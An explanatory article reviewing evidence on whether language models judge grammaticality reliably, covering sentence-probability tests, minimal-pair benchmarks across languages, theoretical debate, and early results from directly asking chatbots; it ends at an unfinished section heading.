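# Can AI models answer linguistic questions reliably? The claims and how to test them

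## Linguistic questions and why language models were trusted with them early

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them many kinds of questions, including questions about language. Someone might ask whether "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is grammatical, or what "Rowan fed his pet chicken" can mean, since the chicken could be either the pet or the food. A student of German might ask where the verb goes in a subordinate clause. A linguist back from fieldwork might type in forty words of a language with almost no written record and ask what rule determines which vowels are breathy.

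These are all metalinguistic questions, meaning questions about language rather than uses of it, but their right answers come from different places. A test needs a gold answer, the one it counts as correct. For the keys and the chicken, English speakers are the authority. The answer to the German question can be found in any reference grammar. The linguist has to find the answer in the forty words themselves by checking whether a proposed rule fits them, and two rules may fit equally well.

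### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers first train a model on text, typically hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Piantadosi's *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024). At every point in that text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error.

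Anyone with access to the forecasts can work out a probability for a whole sentence. The probability of "The keys are here" is the probability of "The" at the start, times the probability of "keys" after "The", times the probability of "are" after "The keys", and so on to the end. The product gets very small very fast, so researchers take logarithms and add:

log P(w₁ … w_N) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_N | w₁ … w_{N−1})

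A sentence's string probability is the probability a language model assigns to that exact sequence of words. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* and point out that a language model gives every string a probability above zero, including strings no speaker would accept. This is sensible in a product, since users make mistakes and the model still has to handle what they type.

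This stage produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, for instance by training it on example instructions with good replies and on people's ratings of its output. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, remarks that the public had no interest in GPT-3 but embraced ChatGPT, its post-trained version. Post-training seems to matter particularly for linguistic questions. Lupyan reports that base models appear unable to say explicitly whether a sentence is grammatical. In preliminary tests, the ability to distinguish "ungrammatical" from "meaningless" appeared after fine-tuning on a small set of example instructions, none of which concerned grammaticality.

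There are two ways to get a model's judgment of a sentence. One is to compute the probability the model assigns to the sentence itself. The other is to ask the model about the sentence, in which case it computes the probability of a reply, "yes" or "no", following the question. Hu and colleagues stress that asking demands much more, because the model must have learned what the word "grammatical" means and must answer questions truthfully. They imagine a model whose training text never contained the word. It could know English sentence structure as well as any other model and still be unable to answer.

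### Grammatical, acceptable, probable

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky compared two sentences, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither makes sense, but English speakers hear only the first as a proper sentence. Presumably nobody had ever uttered either one, or any part of either. Chomsky concluded that any statistical model would therefore rule both out as "equally 'remote' from English" (quoted in Futrell and Mahowald, 2026, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*). So he held that whether a sentence is grammatical, meaning that it follows the rules of the language, must be different from how likely it is.

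Linguists cannot observe grammaticality directly, so they collect acceptability judgments, which are speakers' reports of how natural a sentence sounds. These judgments reflect more than the rules of grammar. For example, "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology," a sentence from Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language*, follows the rules of English, but many readers will have to read it twice. In the generative tradition that Chomsky founded, a sentence is either grammatical or not, and readers stumble on sentences like this because they are hard to process. Other linguists doubt that the line is so sharp. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment in which Lau and colleagues damaged English sentences by machine-translating them into another language and back. People judged the results acceptable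 to varying degrees.

A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and on facts about the world. According to Futrell and Mahowald, GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as likely because "crustaceans" and "expired" are rare words. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". Since Earth has one moon, that ranking is a reasonable prediction of what people write about, but it is no guide to grammar. Researchers who want to use probability as evidence of grammaticality have to hold the words and the message constant by comparing sentences that differ in only one respect.

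### What reliability requires

A reliable source of linguistic answers has to be accurate, meaning that its answers match the gold answers. It also has to be consistent, giving the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, warn that the same prompt, sent twice, can produce substantially different responses. The source should also be calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Finally, it should work across languages, which a score on English doesn't measure. Futrell and Mahowald note that models do best in English and the other languages with internet-scale text. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a chatbot that called every sentence grammatical would be perfectly consistent but wrong about every ungrammatical sentence.

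Accuracy figures need a baseline beside them, the score of some trivial method such as guessing or always giving the most common answer. The standard example is *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which trained a neural network to read a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet…" the answer depends on the subject, "keys", and not on "cabinet". The network was wrong in only 0.83% of cases, but a version that received only the nouns, in order, was wrong in only 4.2%. Most English subjects sit right next to their verbs, so about 95% of the test could be answered without syntax, and a low error rate alone doesn't show that a network has mastered English agreement.

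The most informative cases were the few where the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, because simple strategies do badly on them. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, always answering "singular" 32%, and agreeing with the nearest noun 100%. The full network was wrong 6.5% of the time with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones. The nouns-only version was wrong 46.4% of the time, little better than guessing.

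### Why people trusted the models early on

People trusted language models with linguistic questions early partly because of the training material. A chatbot answers questions about tax law using descriptions of tax law in its training text, but for questions about English, it also has hundreds of billions of tokens of English itself. This is a good reason to expect fluent English but a weaker reason to expect sound judgments about English, because text mostly records what people did write. If a sentence is missing from the text, its absence alone doesn't show whether it is impossible or merely rare, a distinction Chomsky illustrated with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." For a low-resource language, one with little digital text, there are also few examples of the language itself.

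Language models were also trusted early because their output was fluent. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) compares how successive models continued the words "The meaning of life is". A simple model trained on *Moby Dick*, which looked only at the preceding couple of words, wrote "gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish". GPT-2 produced grammatical sentences that didn't quite make sense. GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave answers a person could have written. In early 2023, Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for a story about an ant sinking an aircraft carrier and got a coherent one. A Google search found no match for its opening. These results are impressive, and people have long been quick to infer a mind from fluent text. Mahowald and colleagues call this error the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy and trace it back as far as Eliza,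 a very basic 1960s chatbot to which people attributed intelligence.

The agreement tests looked like firmer evidence, although the first results were discouraging. Linzen and colleagues succeeded with a network trained on the agreement task itself, but one they trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard sentences. They concluded that prediction alone was not enough. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, overturned this conclusion with better-tuned networks of the same general type, which had learned from Wikipedia text in four languages without any training in agreement.

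A network can get the verb right in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" by associating barking with dogs. To prevent this, they also replaced each content word in real sentences with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The network passed an item if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find". The baseline below always picks whichever of the two forms is more common in the training text.

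| Language | Real sentences: baseline | Real sentences: network | Nonsense sentences: baseline | Nonsense sentences: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 54.6% | 92.1% | 54.1% | 85.5% |
| English | 65.9% | 81.0% | 42.5% | 74.1% |
| Hebrew | 67.8% | 94.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Russian | 60.2% | 96.1% | 54.0% | 88.8% |

Gulordava and colleagues also tested native Italian speakers on the same sentences, and the network did nearly as well. Sixty years after Chomsky's example, a statistical model was distinguishing well-formed nonsense from ill-formed nonsense. But the English result rests on only 41 original sentences of two types. The network's accuracy on them was 74%, where chance is 50%, which is far below what one would want from a speaker consulted about the language.

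Scores rose further when Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, ran the same kinds of test on BERT, a Google model of a newer design. On real sentences, BERT chose the right verb form 96% to 97% of the time, even with four distracting nouns between the subject and the verb. On the English nonsense sentences, the two sizes of BERT scored 83% and 80%. BERT had an advantage because it also received the words after the verb, and Goldberg warns against comparing its scores directly with the earlier ones.

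Doubts remained about how the models got agreement right. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports the suspicion that the networks relied on crude rules, such as giving every verb the number of the first noun in the sentence. That rule gets the example of the keys and the cabinet right without any analysis of structure. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) broke up the usual word patterns more thoroughly than Goldberg had. BERT coped with simple nonsense sentences but failed when they contained a single distracting noun. The early agreement results were real, but they depended more on familiar combinations of words than one would guess from the headline scores.

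A last reason was that the training text contains grammars, textbooks and linguistics papers. A model that accurately reproduces a grammar book's account of verb position is enough for a student of German, but recall doesn't help the linguist with the forty unexplained words. Beguš and colleagues think the training text almost certainly included worked solutions to simple linguistics problems, so they wrote new sentences and invented new languages for their tests.

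### Using a language and describing it

The evidence that impressed people most, fluency and agreement scores, shows how well models use language. Students and linguists need true statements about language, and inferring that a model can provide them because it uses language well is the weakest step in the case for trust. Lupyan, a supporter of the models, gives the example of a five-year-old who uses language very competently but can't draw a parse tree (a diagram of a sentence's structure) or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. People learn to use a language before they learn to describe it, which they do through schooling, if at all. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, add that a model may use an entirely different internal system for explicit questions about language than for ordinary text. A model that writes flawless prose may therefore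 still explain grammar badly, and a bad explanation doesn't prove that it lacks the grammar.

Mahowald and colleagues had drawn a related distinction in a paper first posted in January 2023 and revised in 2024. They define formal linguistic competence as getting the form of a language right, which includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are". Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, world knowledge and a sense of other people's minds. They based the distinction on evidence about the human brain. Brain scans show a network of areas that responds to sentences but not to arithmetic, logic or computer code, and some people who have lost nearly all their language to a stroke can still play chess and do arithmetic.

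They concluded that models had come near human level on formal competence in English, but that functional competence remained patchy. This conclusion covers models up to GPT-4, and the part about functional competence is dated. The distinction is still useful for sorting the questions at the start. Choosing "are" over "is" while writing takes formal competence. Explaining the choice to a learner also takes knowledge of grammatical terms and some reasoning, so by these definitions it is largely a functional task, and a model's results on agreement tests give little information about how well it will do.

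### Supporters and sceptics

Piantadosi makes the boldest claim for the models. He argues that they are genuine theories of language and that they undermine Chomsky's approach, because they learned grammar by predicting text, without the principles that Chomsky's school thought a learner must have from birth. Lupyan is less concerned with theories. He argues that a general-purpose network can learn a language if it has a simple learning rule, can track long-distance connections and is trained on a large body of text. If such a model converses well while violating a theory of syntax, he counts that against the theory, because "What counts is use!" The 2025 reports of expert-level analysis went further, since they concerned the models' statements about language as well as their use of it. Quanta Magazine described OpenAI's o1 analysing both sentences and made-up sound systems much as a graduate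 student in linguistics would, in a study by Beguš and colleagues where most of the other models failed.

On the other side, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argue in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* that the right explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". English speakers understand "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that nobody can talk to John. A program that works by analogy, they argue, may well take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, because "John ate" means that John ate something or other. This is a good example of what a wrong answer about meaning would look like, but it is only a prediction, and the article reports no model's answer. The linguist Katzir, quoted by Hu and colleagues, also argued in 2023 that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to such models.

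Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models useless for linguistics. They argue that children acquire language from little input, go through stages that no model goes through, and do so with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, while one AI company reportedly needed 70 megawatts for its machines. They also claim that models learn impossible languages, such as English written backwards, as easily as real ones. Futrell and Mahowald have evidence that models learn English better than impossible variants of it, and the two groups disagree about which variants make a fair test.

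Most of this bears on whether language models resemble human minds, which someone with a question about German verbs doesn't need to settle. A pocket calculator does sums very differently from a child, and nobody distrusts it for that. The sceptical argument that does matter for answers is that the models learn from sequences of words, while grammar is a matter of structure, so what they have learned is not grammar. Futrell and Mahowald call this the String Statistics Strawman. They reply that Chomsky's 1957 argument worked against models that counted short runs of words, but doesn't carry over to networks that can represent structure in what they read. Children learn from sound waves, and nobody infers that children can represent only sound. Futrell and Mahowald consider it an empirical question whether a given model has learned the structure.

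## Comparing the probabilities of paired sentences

A common way to test whether a model has learned a grammatical rule is to compare the probabilities it gives to two sentences. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" form a minimal pair because they differ in only one respect, which makes the first grammatical and the second ungrammatical. A model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should give the first a higher probability. The agreement studies of 2016 to 2019 mostly compared two verb forms at one point in a sentence. Comparing whole sentences extends the method to errors that don't involve verbs.

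### How the test works

The researcher changes one thing in a grammatical sentence to make it ungrammatical, then computes the model's log probability for each version. Suppose the log probabilities are −31.2 for "The cats annoy Tim" and −36.8 for "The cats annoys Tim" (invented figures). The model passes this item because the grammatical sentence has the log probability closer to zero, which means the model treats it as more likely. With natural logarithms, the gap of 5.6 makes it about 270 times as likely, but a gap of 0.1 in the same direction would also count as a pass.

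The score for a whole test is the share of pairs that the model passes:

accuracy = (pairs where log P(grammatical) > log P(ungrammatical)) / (all pairs)

Guessing gives 50%. Nobody asks the model a question at any stage, so the test works on base models.

When a model scores a whole sentence, the words after the error also affect the result. A model might rank "The cats are numerous" above "The cats is numerous" only because "are numerous" is a more common phrase than "is numerous", without connecting the verb to "cats". *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) compared whole-sentence scoring with two methods that score only the critical word. Overall results were similar, although individual models did noticeably better or worse on some kinds of error depending on the method.

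The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, so nearly all the scores below come from models whose weights anyone can download. These models do not include the strongest commercial chatbots.

### BLiMP and its human baseline

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, is the English test that most later ones imitate. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 areas of grammar. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled the templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items.

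To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 self-reported native English speakers choose the better sentence in five pairs from each set. The majority choice matched the label for 96.4% of pairs, while individual choices matched it 88.6% of the time. The 88.6% figure is reported beside the models' scores, and it includes careless mistakes by online workers paid 25 cents for five judgments. A score of 92% therefore doesn't show that a model knows English better than people do.

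The table shows accuracy in four of the 12 areas for GPT-2 (2019) and a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it.

| Area | Example pair (grammatical / ungrammatical) | 5-gram | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
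| "Ever", "any" and similar words | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Limits on forming questions | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| All 12 areas | | 61.2% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

GPT-2 scored close to people on agreement but well below them on the last two areas. Warstadt and colleagues also trained two older kinds of network on growing amounts of text. Extending the trend, they estimated that these networks would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to reach human level on the hardest areas.

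Later models reached that level with far less training text, at least for words like "ever". Linguists call these negative polarity items because they mostly need a negation or something like it. For example, "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not (in most varieties of English). *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 multilingual models on such pairs in 33 languages, using mostly natural sentences. On English, all 12 scored between 98.1% and 99.1%. One of them, Llama 3.1, belongs to a family trained on about 15 trillion (1.5 × 10¹³) tokens. The earlier test used different sentences, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the old forecast was clearly too pessimistic.

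### Languages with less text

A model's English scores give little idea of how it will do in Icelandic. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages, but every pair tests only whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject in number, person or gender.

Jumelet and colleagues built the pairs with a program that searched a large collection of sentences annotated by linguists for grammatical structure, found subjects and their verbs, and looked up the wrong form of each verb in tables of word forms. The program also had to check that the "wrong" form was really wrong. Plural subjects that came before their verb took a singular verb 1.1% of the time in Dutch texts but 83.9% of the time in Turkish, where plural marking on the verb is optional. Without this check, models would have lost points for ranking a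 correct Turkish sentence above a rarer alternative.

They tested 42 models on the result. The table shows the base versions of some of the largest. It groups languages into the bottom 60%, the next 30% and the top 10% by how much text they have in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web.

| Model | Little text | Medium | Much text | English | All 101 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 90.2% |
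| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 90.2% |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | 72.6% | 92.0% | 95.7% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 74.4% | 84.6% | 92.5% | 99.5% | 82.7% |

The four models score nearly the same on English but differ by up to 12 points on the middle group. OLMo 2 has the best English score in the table but the worst overall score. The English scores are therefore almost no help in choosing a model for questions about Slovak or Faroese.

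Model size helped, but training on text in a single language helped more. Goldfish is a set of small models, each trained on at most a gigabyte of text in one language. Across the 70 languages that have a Goldfish model, the set averaged 93.8%, compared with 93.2% for Gemma 3 and 92.6% for Llama 3. In 14 languages, Goldfish was significantly better than every other model. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that models can do worse on a language when its text is only a tiny part of their training data.

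Post-training lowered scores by about 3.3 points on average, after adjusting for model size and family. The base version of Gemma 3 scored 90.2%, while the chat version, which is the one people put questions to, scored 85.8%.

Results from late 2026 are higher but still uneven. On Güven and colleagues' polarity test, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters averaged 97.9% over the 33 languages, and all 12 multilingual models together averaged 92.0%. The 12-model average was lower on Icelandic (77.7%) and Norwegian Nynorsk (83.1%). Güven and colleagues also compared six models on the agreement and polarity tests in the 28 languages the tests share. The models averaged 94.4% on the agreement pairs and 89.7% on the polarity pairs. The best models scored almost the same on both, while OLMo 2 scored 11.3 points lower on the polarity pairs.

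Agreement seems to be one of the easier parts of grammar for models, so a high MultiBLiMP score can overstate how well a model knows a language. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) contains hand-written pairs for 50 points of Romanian grammar, including several that English lacks, such as the marker "pe" before certain direct objects. At least 50 native speakers judged each pair, and they chose the intended sentence 96% of the time on the pairs with a clear error. EuroLLM scored 96% on the Romanian part of MultiBLiMP but 82% on the hand-written pairs. RoBERT, a much smaller model trained only on Romanian, scored 98% and 92%.

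*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of multilingual training, likewise calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple". For Japanese, it used an existing set of pairs but left out the kinds that depend on words far apart, where models had scored as low as 17%. Chance is 50%, so a model scoring 17% ranks the ungrammatical sentence higher in most pairs. Leaving these pairs out made sense for a check of basic ability, but an average over the rest would be a poor measure of ability in Japanese as a whole.

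### What a sentence's probability is made of

These tests take for granted that a difference in probability within a pair reflects grammar. The section before this one gave some reasons for doubt, such as rare words and facts about the world. Hu and colleagues worked out in 2025 when the assumption holds. In their account, someone who writes a sentence has a message in mind, m, and then either puts it into words by the rules of the language (g = 1) or makes a slip (g = 0). The same string s could arise in several ways, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

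P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

The sum runs over every message m and both values of g. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message. P(g | m) is the probability that they do so with or without a slip, depending on the value of g, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that they produce exactly the string s.

For simplicity, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as different messages. They also assume that slips are rare, about equally rare for every message, and usually produce something close to the intended wording.

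They illustrate this with a tiny language of eight strings, each made by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the strings are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". The other five can only be produced by mistake. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

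Some invented numbers show how this can happen in a model that has learned the rule. Say that people write about the moon 1,000 times as often as about several moons, that one sentence in 100 contains a slip, and that a slip can take five equally likely forms. Counting the several-moons message as one unit of probability gives:

- "The moons emerge": 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 units
- "The moon emerge": 1,000 × 0.01 × 1/5 = 2 units
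- "The moon emerges": 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 units

The misspelt sentence about a common subject is twice as likely as the correct sentence about an odd one. A model of English text ought to reproduce that ranking, so it is not a failure to learn agreement. The fair comparison is between "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge", which have the same message, and the grammatical sentence is about 500 times as likely.

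The reason shows up in the formula. When slips are rare, the logarithm of a grammatical sentence's probability is roughly that of its message. For an ungrammatical sentence s′ whose most likely message is the same, there is an extra cost for the slip:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

Here ε is the probability of a slip, and the constant reflects how many kinds of slip are possible. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels log P(m), leaving a difference that depends only on the slip.

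A pair that looks minimal can still fail this condition. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one letter, and Hu and colleagues count them among the seven minimal pairs in their tiny language. But a reader would take the second as a slip for "The moon emerges", so the messages differ. Another of their examples pairs "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The first is grammatical, but sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about someone called Cordelia.

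### Three predictions and a test on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from the theory and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, nearly all from existing benchmarks. They used GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for English, and a smaller model from each family for Chinese.

They predicted that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. If probability reflected grammar alone, every ungrammatical sentence would have a probability near zero, whatever it was about. The two probabilities were strongly correlated in both languages, and the correlation was generally weaker when the paired sentences differed more in meaning.

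Another prediction was that sentence pairs with a larger gap in log probability would have a larger gap in speakers' ratings. This also held in both languages. The evidence is weakest for the prediction that this relationship would again be weaker for loosely matched pairs. It was weaker in English, but not clearly so in Chinese, where the test had only 213 items.

The remaining prediction was that probability would poorly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences once they were out of their pairs. Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences of five English datasets and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Raw probability and four versions adjusted for factors such as length and word frequency all scored 0.75 or lower. When each sentence was compared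 with its own partner, the models were correct about 80% of the time.

The gap between 75% and 80% is smaller than one might expect from the moon example. But 75% is an upper limit, and the versions that correct for length did best. Even an adjusted probability gets at least a quarter of the random comparisons wrong.

### Should a model need the second sentence?

Critics had already cited this poor sorting as evidence against the models. In 2024, Hu and a partly different team reported that two versions of GPT-3 scored at or near the maximum on paired sentences. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people don't need pairs, because a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, and a speaker can tell from that sentence alone. They argued that if probability reflects knowledge of grammar, grammatical sentences should fall above some cut-off and ungrammatical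 ones below it.

They looked for a cut-off in the same data, but even the best possible one classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one GPT-3 version and 58% for the other. The two groups of sentences overlapped heavily. Leivada and her co-authors also say, in a passage that Hu and colleagues quote in their 2025 paper, that needing such comparisons "already counts as an inherent discrepancy from humans".

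Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts the overlap, even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly. If the model gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", no cut-off can classify both correctly. Sentence length also causes overlap, because grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long and longer sentences tend to be less probable. So for any ungrammatical sentence with nonzero probability, there are infinitely many less probable grammatical ones. Chomsky wrote in 1957 that if one ranked strings by their statistical likeness to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list".

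The reply is convincing on the narrow question. Failing to find a cut-off doesn't show that a model lacks grammar, because a sentence's probability also depends on its subject matter and length. But this doesn't show that the model can judge a single sentence, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that it does. They are themselves puzzled that models which almost always write grammatical text give such overlapping probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Leivada and colleagues are also right that comparing paired probabilities with people's ratings of single sentences gives models and people different tasks. BLiMP and its Romanian successor avoid this by having people choose between the same two sentences as the model, and it would be good if more tests did.

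### How pair scores come out too high

A model can pass a minimal pair without using the grammatical rule it tests. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) wrote a simple rule for each of BLiMP's 67 sets, referring only to things like a word's position or whether a certain word is present. These rules averaged 84.35% accuracy, more than GPT-2's 81.5%, and got 14 sets entirely right. On Zorro, a similar test with a child's vocabulary, such rules averaged 93.97%. One Zorro set about question formation can be solved with the rule "choose the sentence whose third word from the end is *the*".

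These rules had an unfair advantage over a language model, because the people who wrote them had seen the test and could write a new rule for each set, while a language model isn't told what will be tested. Still, the result shows that many sets can't distinguish a model that has learned the structure from one that uses a shortcut. This is largely because of the templates. In four of BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement, the subject is next to the verb, and in the other two it is always the first noun. A thousand sentences from one template are also much weaker evidence than a thousand varied sentences, since one shortcut can work for all of them.

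Warstadt and colleagues argued that simple word statistics can't solve BLiMP, because the 5-gram model scored 61.2%. That seems right for the test as a whole, but the same model reached 79.5% on irregular verb forms, so an average can hide areas where short runs of words are often enough to pick the right sentence. Güven and colleagues therefore split their polarity pairs by whether a 5-gram model got them right. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs it got right and 87.7% on the rest. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 2.8 points for the largest. This suggests that such shortcuts explain a good part of small models' performance and much less of larger models'.

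Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also tested more varied pairs from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook. A model that looked at only three words at a time did about as well on these as BabyBERTa, a small neural network trained on the kind of language children hear. The material has eight sentences for each construction, with different words. The neural models' scores varied by at least 0.45 standard deviations across the eight, compared with 0.29 for people's ratings. Changing the words shouldn't change whether a construction is grammatical, so this is a reason to doubt the models' consistency. However, the models were small and from 2021 or earlier.

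Word frequency can help or hurt. In BLiMP's "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark", the two sentences contain different verbs, and a model could pass because it finds "disturbing" the more ordinary word. Length has a similar effect, because every extra token lowers the total. Even the way a model cuts words into tokens matters. Jumelet and colleagues found that models did worse when the correct verb form broke into more pieces than the wrong one. A common remedy is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Popa and colleagues used for Romanian:

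SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log P₁(s)) / (number of tokens in s)

P₁(s) is the probability the sentence would have if each word were drawn independently according to its overall frequency. Subtracting it removes the effect of rare words, and the division adjusts for sentence length.

Some items are faulty. Güven and colleagues asked speakers of 17 languages to review samples of their pairs, and in 61 of the 638 judgments (9.6%) the speakers said the pair lacked the intended contrast. The rate for English was 30%. English and German had the highest rates, apparently because a supposedly ungrammatical sentence more often had a second, acceptable reading. The samples overrepresented pairs on which the models had been very confident, rightly or wrongly, so the rate for the whole test was probably different. The team then corrected or dropped the faulty items. Popa and colleagues showed 528 items to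 Romanian speakers and removed 13 for flaws such as a second agreement error. An extra error in the ungrammatical sentence makes a pair too easy, while a pair with two good sentences penalises models at random.

Pairs written by AI models may be easier than pairs written by linguists, even when human checkers have approved every one. Popa and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 draft 6,000 further Romanian pairs on the same 50 points of grammar, and kept the 5,942 on which the human checkers fully agreed. EuroLLM scored 91% on these, compared with 82% on the linguists' pairs. The other three ready-made models also did better, by 3 to 8 points, but the small networks that the team trained from scratch did not improve consistently. Perhaps Claude writes more typical sentences, which are easier for models trained on a lot of web text to rank.

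### From a pair score to a user's question

In a paired test, a linguist has already decided that exactly one of the two sentences is ungrammatical. A person who asks a chatbot whether "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is correct has only one sentence and doesn't yet know whether it is grammatical. A model will also rank one sentence above the other when both are grammatical, as with "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents", or when both are ungrammatical.

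The chatbot's answer also depends on the probability of a reply, not of the sentence, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The best scores on paired sentences mostly belong to base models, which are trained differently from chatbots. A score of 98% is also an average over pairs that mostly have clear answers, while people probably ask more often about sentences they find doubtful. A learner who wants to know why "is" is wrong needs to be told that the subject is "keys", and two log probabilities don't provide that explanation even when they rank the sentences correctly.

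## Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical

Researchers can test whether a model recognizes grammatical sentences by asking it directly. They put a question such as "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" in front of the sentence and compare the model's answer with the gold answer. Users ask models in the same way, and linguists have long questioned speakers like this. The method can also be used on commercial chatbots whose probabilities outsiders can't see. The early results were poor, and researchers disagreed about whether the models or the question caused them.

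### Eighty sentences and a bias towards "yes"

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatical. The models were two versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. The sentences covered eight points of grammar, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Some were easy to misjudge. For example, "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did" sounds fine but compares a number of couples with one woman. Each model judged every sentence ten times, giving 800 answers per model.

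Half the sentences were grammatical, so a perfect judge would have said "yes" half the time. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the two before them.

| Model and date | Answered "yes" | Correct | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, November 2022 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003, January 2023 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 84% |
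| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82% | 68% |

The model text-davinci-003 accepted most of the ungrammatical sentences, so only about 53% of the sentences it judged grammatical actually were. Testing it on grammatical sentences alone would have hidden this problem and made it look excellent. None of the three models did better than guessing on the ungrammatical sentences.

The models also answered inconsistently. When asked about the same sentence ten times, they gave their less common answer 1.84 times on average (an even split would be five). Taking the majority answer didn't help, because it was "yes" even more often (85% of the time, compared with 74.7% for single answers). Repeating a question can reduce random variation but can't remove a bias toward one answer.

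Dentella and colleagues gave the same sentences to 80 native speakers, who answered by pressing one of two keys. The speakers did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones, and they improved as the sentences were repeated. The researchers concluded that the models didn't detect the violations at all and couldn't serve as theories of human language.

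### The same sentences scored by probability

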